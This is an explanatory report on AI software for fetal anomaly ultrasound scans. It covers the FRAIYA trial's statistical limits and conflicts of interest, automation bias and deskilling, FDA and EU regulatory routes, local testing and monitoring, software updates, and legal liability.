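The largest trial so far, FRAIYA, began recruiting in April 2026. According to its registration, ISRCTN's *Fetal ultrasound randomised trial of AI-assisted workflow for anomaly detection* (2026), it aims to enrol 9,566 women at hospitals in London, Liverpool and Kent. Each woman has her routine anomaly scan, and random assignment determines whether the sonographer uses the software. In the software group, an expert then reviews the scan with the help of a second program. The two main outcomes are scan length and the share of anomalies detected.

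FRAIYA corrects several of PROMETHEUS's weaknesses. It recruits women in working clinics at the normal stage of pregnancy, before anyone knows whether the fetus has an anomaly. It also follows the babies after birth, so it can count defects that both methods miss. In June 2026 the researchers added referrals, repeat scans and positive predictive value to the outcomes, which should show whether any extra detections come with more false positives and follow-up.

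The trial is still small for its most important question. Half of 9,566 is 4,783 women in each group. If 1.5% of the fetuses are affected, each group will have about 72 cases. Suppose the standard scan finds 70% of them and the software group 80%:

margin = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/72 + 0.8 × 0.2/72) ≈ 0.14

The 10-point improvement would have an interval from about −4 to 24 points, which is consistent with anything from a slight harm to a large benefit. King's College London's *Spinout team awarded £1.75 million NIHR grant for AI-powered fetal ultrasound trial* (2025) puts congenital abnormalities at roughly 2% of pregnancies. At that rate, each group would have 96 cases and the margin would be 12 points, which is still too wide. The share among participants may well be below 2%, because FRAIYA excludes high-risk pregnancies and fetuses with a confirmed anomaly.

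To have an 80% chance of showing a rise in the detection rate from 70% to 80%, a trial would need about 290 affected fetuses in each group, or about 39,000 women in total at a prevalence of 1.5%. With only 72 affected fetuses per group, the software would have to raise the rate to about 89% for the trial to have the same chance of showing an improvement. A trial of that smaller size would include about 29 fetuses with heart defects per group, at a prevalence of 6 in 1,000, which is hardly more than in PROMETHEUS.

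FRAIYA will be much better at measuring time and false alarms. If scan times vary as much as in the pilot's 782 routine recordings, the margin of error on the average time saved will be around 16 seconds, ignoring differences between sonographers. If specificity is about 98% in both groups, the margin of error on the difference between them will be about 0.6 percentage points.

A positive result would be hard to attribute because the software group gets both live assistance and an expert review, while the standard group gets neither. If detection improves, the expert review may account for most of the improvement, as the clip study suggests. The researchers could partly separate the two effects by reporting what the sonographer had concluded before the review. They should also report the expert's time, since the scan can become shorter while the total work grows.

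The trial's registered completion date, 30 June 2027, is also too early for all the women to complete their follow-up. The last women are due to join on 5 April 2027, and each is to be followed for 26 weeks, until her baby is six weeks old, so follow-up would run to early October. Only women who join by the end of December 2026 would complete it by the registered date. If the researchers stop then, they may miss some defects that doctors find only after birth, which would make both groups' detection rates look too high.

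The people running the trial also have a financial interest in it. Nine of the researchers behind PROMETHEUS are founders and shareholders of Fraiya, the company that makes the software. Reza Razavi and Jacqueline Matthew lead the new trial, and Digital Health's *AI-enabled pregnancy ultrasound to be trialled in NHS hospitals* (2025) lists them as the company's chief executive and chief medical officer. Public funding and randomisation through the university's clinical trials unit offer some protection against bias, but an analysis by people with no stake in the company would offer more.

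### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. With plane recognition, a sonographer might treat a full progress bar as a sign that the anatomy is normal, or accept a poor image because the software proposed it.

Day and colleagues say that PROMETHEUS addressed the risk of inattention to anomalies and that the findings are reassuring. The similar detection rates are mildly reassuring. So are the four false suspicions in the assisted scans, because they show that sonographers were still looking for problems that the software had not flagged. But the interval is wide enough to include a substantial loss of sensitivity. Each sonographer also used the software for no more than three scans, on a day when they knew an anomaly might be present. Complacency is more likely to develop over hundreds of normal scans in which the software is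 nearly always right.

The trial cannot show whether the saved images were poorer because sonographers trusted the software too much (automation bias) or because they had nothing better to choose. They approved many images that experts later rejected, but the software often gave them no good alternative, and under the protocol they were not supposed to save extra images by hand.

The strongest evidence of the problem comes from other kinds of screening. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that they believed came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 80% and 20%. The suggestions concerned diagnosis, so the finding applies most directly to software that flags anomalies,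 such as the second program in FRAIYA. It is unknown whether a wrong tick beside "four-chamber view" misleads a sonographer as badly.

The same method would work for fetal scans. Researchers could make the software tick off a plane that the sonographer had not obtained, or propose an image with a visible defect as a normal example, and count how often sonographers noticed the error. They would have to run the test on volunteers outside routine care, or correct each error before the woman left. Neither the pilot nor PROMETHEUS included such a test, and FRAIYA's registration does not list one.

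### Loss of skill

If software saves and measures every plane, sonographers will get less practice at this. They will still steer the probe, so the skills most at risk are choosing the best moment to freeze the image, judging whether the plane is right and placing the calipers. Trainees who start with the software may never learn these skills properly, but they will need them whenever the software fails, which was not rare in PROMETHEUS.

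Day and colleagues did not measure loss of skill, and three scans per sonographer would have been too few to do so. They suggest that sonographers should continue to do some scans without the software. Nobody appears to have studied how many of these scans sonographers would need to do to keep their skills in fetal ultrasound.

Colonoscopy provides some evidence that doctors can lose skill after working with AI. Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), compared unassisted examinations at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI to spot growths in the bowel. The share of examinations in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the fall. The result also may not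 apply to sonographers, because finding a plane with a probe is a different task from spotting a growth on a screen.

FRAIYA could provide the first direct evidence of whether using the software weakens sonographers' own skills in fetal scanning. It randomises women, so the same sonographers will probably perform both assisted and standard scans for a year. If their standard scans became slower, less complete or less accurate, the researchers could compare them with scans by colleagues who had never used the software. A decline would also distort the trial's main result, because assisted scans would look better when compared with worse standard scans.

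## Approving, installing and monitoring a system in a maternity service

Hospitals can buy plane-recognition software before FRAIYA's results are available. Regulators already allow companies to sell it, mostly based on tests on stored images. Approval means that the company has stated what the product is for, tested it for that purpose and set up a system for managing its risks. The hospital still has to find out whether the product works on its own machines and patients.

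### Clearance by substantial equivalence

Most of this software reaches the American market through a procedure called 510(k), after a section of the law on medical devices. The company must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness.

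The predicate can be a device with a quite different use. BrightHeart's fetal heart software, Fetal EchoScan, first gained clearance by comparison with EchoGo Pro, which assesses adults for coronary artery disease from heart scans taken under stress. In the summary published by the FDA, BrightHeart argues that both products use machine learning to help a physician diagnose cardiovascular disease, so both raise the same questions about whether they do it correctly. This equivalence is no evidence that Fetal EchoScan can find fetal heart defects, because EchoGo Pro never had to find them. The useful evidence comes from the tests on fetal hearts that BrightHeart still had to carry out.

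Version 3 of Sonio Detect, which recognises planes, used version 2 as its predicate, and version 2 used the original. The original's predicate was SonoLyst, a feature of a GE ultrasound machine, according to Innolitics' *Sonio Detect*, a copy of the FDA record. Sonio's summaries for versions 2 and 3 both describe clinical studies as "not necessary" to establish equivalence. A company can therefore extend a chain of predicates for years without anyone testing whether sonographers find more anomalies with the software than without it.

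### Two cleared products

The FDA cleared version 1.2 of Fetal EchoScan in December 2025 (FDA, 2025) and version 3 of Sonio Detect in March 2026 (FDA, 2026).

| | Sonio Detect v3 | Fetal EchoScan v1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Recognises views, finds structures and checks image quality | Reports eight findings that suggest a heart defect |
| Stage of pregnancy | 11 to 41 weeks | 18 to 24 weeks |
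| Test data | 22,496 images | 877 examinations from 11 centres |
| Sensitivity | 90.1% for 40 later-pregnancy views | 98.4% for any finding |
| Specificity | 99.3% for the same views | 97.0% for any finding |
| Excluded patients | None named | Under 18, multiple pregnancies, heterotaxy |
| Supported machines | GE, Canon, Philips, Samsung | Fujifilm, GE, Philips, Samsung, Toshiba |
| Test with clinicians | None | 14 readers of stored scans |

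Sonio Detect analyses the images and clips the sonographer sends to it, so the test covered pictures that somebody had chosen to save, not whole scans. The software highlights in yellow any view or quality check it cannot confirm, and the sonographer can overrule it.

The specificity of 99.3% is less impressive than it looks. Software that gives every image one of 40 labels could get 10% of them wrong and still have an average specificity of 99.7%. If the views are equally common and the errors are spread evenly, each view wrongly receives only about 0.26% of the images that show something else.

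Specificity, the share of images without a structure in which the software correctly reports it missing, varied by structure. It was 95.1% for the brain structures in later pregnancy but 85.2% for the parts of the spine, so the software reported a part of the spine as present in about one in seven images that did not show it.

Version 2, which the FDA (2024) cleared, had a sensitivity of 93.7% for 18 later-pregnancy views. The figure for version 3 is lower, but Sonio added views and used a different test set, so a hospital that upgrades cannot tell from the two summaries whether recognition of the original 18 views improved or worsened. The right outflow view was a separate item in version 2 and is missing from the list of 40, although the newer summary still includes it among the structures the software can find. A buyer should ask Sonio whether the list or the description is correct.

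For Fetal EchoScan, three paediatric cardiologists decided by majority vote which findings were present. Judging from the published margins of error, about 311 of the 877 fetuses (35%) had at least one finding, a far higher share than in routine screening. The sensitivity in the table counts inconclusive results as negative. Counting them as positive raises sensitivity to 99.0% and lowers specificity to 95.8%. As in the reader study, the software was scored on findings visible in the recordings, not on defects that doctors confirmed after birth.

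One of the exclusions is heterotaxy, an abnormal left-right arrangement of the organs, often with a serious heart defect. A sonographer cannot know that a fetus has it before the examination, so cannot reliably keep these cases away from the software. The approved use also requires interpretable clips of the three heart views that many routine scans lack.

Both summaries mention analyses by BMI, race and machine, but neither gives the figures. Canon bought Toshiba's medical business in 2016, so a hospital with newer Canon machines should ask whether "Toshiba" in BrightHeart's list of machines includes them. Product names also change, and BrightHeart's *Product Regulatory Information* (2026) describes "B-Right AI Platform" as a marketing term for several separate devices. A hospital therefore has to check each product and version in a sales offer against the clearance for that product and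 version.

### The European Union

In the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark under the Medical Device Regulation to sell its software. For all but the lowest-risk products, an independent organisation called a notified body first checks the technical file and the clinical evidence. That evidence can consist largely of published studies and tests on stored images, so a CE mark does not show that the software helps find more anomalies.

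The AI Act treats medical AI as high-risk if a notified body must assess it, as the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. The manufacturer will then have to meet requirements on training data, logging, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring, in addition to the device rules.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2027. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, a guide from the law firm Cooley. A product model already on the market by then can stay on sale without meeting them until its design changes significantly. A hospital could therefore buy software in 2029 that has never had to comply with the high-risk rules. Cooley also gives a date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may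 matter for public hospitals.

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies have published one standard, on quality management, and are still developing the rest.

The rules may change again before they apply. In December 2025 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) set out a reform of the medical device rules that would also change how the AI Act covers devices. Taylor Wessing expects the reform to make the device rules the main framework, with the AI Act applying to medical devices only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee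 approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The reform is not yet law. In a mid-2026 report, the Council of the EU expected the Parliament to vote on its position in early 2027.

The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members earn money from those checks, but the concern is relevant to plane classifiers. RAPS reports that the Commission also wants to avoid placing software that has little effect on patients in a higher risk class. If a plane classifier moved into the lowest class on the grounds that it only labels images, it would no longer need a notified body and could also lose its high-risk status.

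### The United Kingdom and the professional bodies

Great Britain has its own device rules, enforced by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), and also accepts CE-marked devices. Some diagnostic software can still fall into the lowest British risk class, for which the manufacturer declares compliance without an outside check, though the MHRA has proposed stricter classification. Northern Ireland follows the EU device rules. Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act, but English hospitals must follow a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, which requires them to record the hazards of new health software and have a qualified clinician oversee the work.

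Device approval does not make a tool part of national screening. The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, does not appear to have recommended AI for the anomaly scan, and the English programme's rules do not appear to require or forbid it. FRAIYA uses the software in NHS clinics, but as research. A hospital that adopted it outside a trial would still have to obtain the required views, archive the six required images and meet the referral standards.

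Guidelines from ISUOG and the ACR set out which views a sonographer should obtain, but neither body appears to have published a recommendation for or against software that recognises those views. Whether to use it is therefore largely up to individual hospitals.

### Testing the software locally

A hospital can test the software before any woman's care depends on it:

1. **Fix the conditions.** Record the software version, its settings and the ultrasound machines. Write the stopping rules before the first scan.
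2. **Run it silently.** The software analyses consecutive scans, in the order the women arrive, while the sonographer works as usual and does not see its output. A scan that it cannot process counts as a failure.
3. **Compare it with the sonographer.** A second sonographer, who does not know which answer came from the software, reviews every disagreement and a random sample of agreements. The sample is needed because the software and the first sonographer can make the same mistake.
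4. **Break down the results.** Count failures separately for each machine and BMI group.
5. **Apply the stopping rules.** If the software passes, a few sonographers use it live while someone continues to check the saved images.

The most important failure to count is a false tick, which happens when the software marks as obtained a required view that is missing or inadequate. The invented results below show scans with at least one false tick.

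| | BMI under 30 | BMI 30 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Newer machine | 0 of 150 | 1 of 50 |
| Older machine | 1 of 60 | 4 of 40 |

The overall rate is 2% (6 of 300), but it is 10% for women with a BMI of 30 or more on the older machine. That group had only 40 scans, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 23%. Before deciding, the hospital should test the software on more of these women or leave it off on that machine.

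Stopping rules also need numerical limits. For example, a service that would accept false ticks in 1% of scans but not in 4% could stop the test if it found them in eight or more of 300 scans. Software with a true rate of 1% would fail this test about 1% of the time, and software with a true rate of 4% would pass about 9% of the time. The invented product would pass overall, which is why each group needs its own limit. Some events should stop the test at once, such as the software filing an image under the wrong woman's name.

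Silent running measures the software's mistakes but cannot measure whether sonographers notice them, so automation bias can appear only once sonographers use the software live.

### What 300 scans can show

Suppose the software completes 300 scans without a single false tick. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of this happening is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that gives a 5% chance:

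(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/300 = 1%

Under the rule of three, a system with no failures in *n* scans could still have a true failure rate as high as about 3/*n*. In a hospital that does 5,000 anomaly scans a year, a 1% failure rate would mean 50 women a year with a false tick. If the test included a group of 30 women and the system had no failures among them, its true failure rate for that group could still be as high as about 10%.

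As with any margin of error, *n* has to count women, not frames or views.

Three hundred scans are too few to measure sensitivity for anomalies. At 6 heart defects per 1,000 fetuses, they would include about two, with a 16% chance of including none. If the software flagged both of two affected hearts, its measured sensitivity would be 100%, but the result would still be compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 22%. Measuring a sensitivity of about 80% to within 10 points requires around 62 affected hearts, or 10,000 scans. This hospital would need two years to do that many, plus time to find the defects that everyone missed.

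A hospital can add stored scans of fetuses with confirmed defects, including some that screening missed, and report the results for these scans separately. English hospitals may have few suitable recordings because they are not required to archive the heart views. They could start saving clips before they choose a product.

### What to monitor after installation

A service has to collect the same figures for several months before installation to have a baseline. The times below are rough estimates for a hospital that does 5,000 scans a year.

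| Signal | What a change could mean | Time to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Planes missed | A fault, or trouble with one machine | Days to weeks |
| Repeat scans | A stricter or more lenient quality check | About a month |
| Referrals | Biased measurements, or changed thresholds | One to three months |
| Positive predictive value | More or fewer false alarms | Six months or more |
| Anomalies found after birth | More or fewer missed defects | First cases in about five months, a reliable trend in years |

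The rates of missed planes and repeat scans are the quickest signals to appear, but also the easiest to misread. A fall in either could mean that sonographers are getting better images or that the software is accepting bad ones. Someone therefore needs to check a random sample of saved images without seeing how the software classified them. If 5% of scans contain a wrongly accepted image, a reviewer who checks 20 scans a month has a 64% chance of seeing at least one such image that month.

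Positive predictive value takes longer to measure because each woman referred needs a final diagnosis, which may depend on genetic tests or an examination after birth. If the hospital refers 150 women a year and half of them have an affected fetus, an estimate from three months of referrals has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so only a large change would show up that soon.

Counting missed anomalies is the slowest way to detect a change in performance. Most babies are born four or five months after the scan, and doctors may not notice some heart defects until weeks later. If 1.5% of fetuses are affected, the hospital will scan about 75 affected fetuses a year. Detecting a 10-point change in sensitivity takes about 290 affected fetuses per group, which would mean nearly four years of scans before the software is installed and as many afterwards. Hospitals that use the same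 product would learn much sooner by pooling their results through the national register. Each missed defect still deserves an immediate review of the saved images, since one case can reveal a fault that would not show in the averages.

### Updates and failures

A software update can change a model's output even when the model itself stays the same. In June 2026 the FDA cleared a version of Sonio Suspect, Sonio's product for flagging anomalies, that runs inside other manufacturers' ultrasound machines (FDA, 2026). Sonio rewrote the program in another programming language but kept the model weights and decision thresholds, then repeated the original test on the same data.

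| | Original version | Rewritten version |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity | 93.2% | 92.5% |
| Average specificity | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Sensitivity for reversed abdominal organs | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| Specificity for reversed abdominal organs | 99.3% | 97.4% |

The averages barely changed, and the new version met all the criteria Sonio had set in advance. But false alarms for reversed abdominal organs rose from 0.7% to 2.6% of unaffected cases. Fetal EchoScan's results also changed between its original version and version 1.2, although BrightHeart describes the algorithm as exactly the same. Judging by the published percentages, version 1.2 flagged two more of the 311 affected fetuses and four more of the 566 unaffected ones.

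A hospital should keep a fixed set of its own scans, including difficult ones, and run them through every new version of the software. Staff should look at each scan whose result changed, because gains and losses can cancel out in the average. They should do the same after an update to the ultrasound machine. Sonio Detect's analysis runs on the company's servers, so the hospital may have nothing to install when the software changes. The hospital's contract should require advance notice of updates, a version number on every result and a way to return to the previous version.

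If the system stops working, the sonographer has to complete the scan by hand. A fault that nobody notices is more dangerous. At 5,000 scans a year, one that goes undetected for three weeks affects about 290 women. The hospital would have to switch the software off, list everyone scanned since the last known good result and have a person review their images.

The reviewers should start with the women closest to the 23-week limit on repeat scans, which comes three weeks after a scan at 20 weeks. Women who have passed the limit may need a specialist's advice instead of an ordinary repeat scan. The hospital should also report the fault to the manufacturer and the regulator, since other hospitals may be using the same version.

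### Who answers for an error

No court appears to have ruled on an anomaly that a sonographer missed while using plane-recognition software, so liability has to be worked out from general law. In England, a family would normally claim against the hospital trust, which is legally responsible for its employees' negligence. The court would ask whether the sonographer met the standard of a competent professional. It would be hard to defend a sonographer who accepted a plainly inadequate image because the software marked it as adequate, or a hospital that chose to use the software on an ultrasound machine the software's manufacturer does not support.

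The manufacturers' documents leave the decision with the clinician. BrightHeart's summary states that Fetal EchoScan does not replace the physician, and Sonio's states that nobody should base a patient's care solely on Sonio Suspect's results. These statements define the approved use but do not determine who would be liable for a defective product. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court allowed patients to sue over a device cleared through 510(k), partly because the 510(k) review concerned equivalence more than safety.

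The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product. A manufacturer can be liable for harm caused by a defect, including one it introduces through an update. British product liability law dates from 1987, and it remains uncertain how it applies to software supplied on its own.

Responsibility is harder to divide when the software is built into an ultrasound machine. For the new version of Sonio Suspect, Sonio supplies the algorithm, while the machine's manufacturer designs the screen, connects the two systems and validates the result. A missed defect could involve both companies, the hospital and the sonographer. To work out what went wrong, an investigator would need the original frame, the software version, its output and any change the sonographer made. Before signing the contract, the hospital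 should check that the system records all four.
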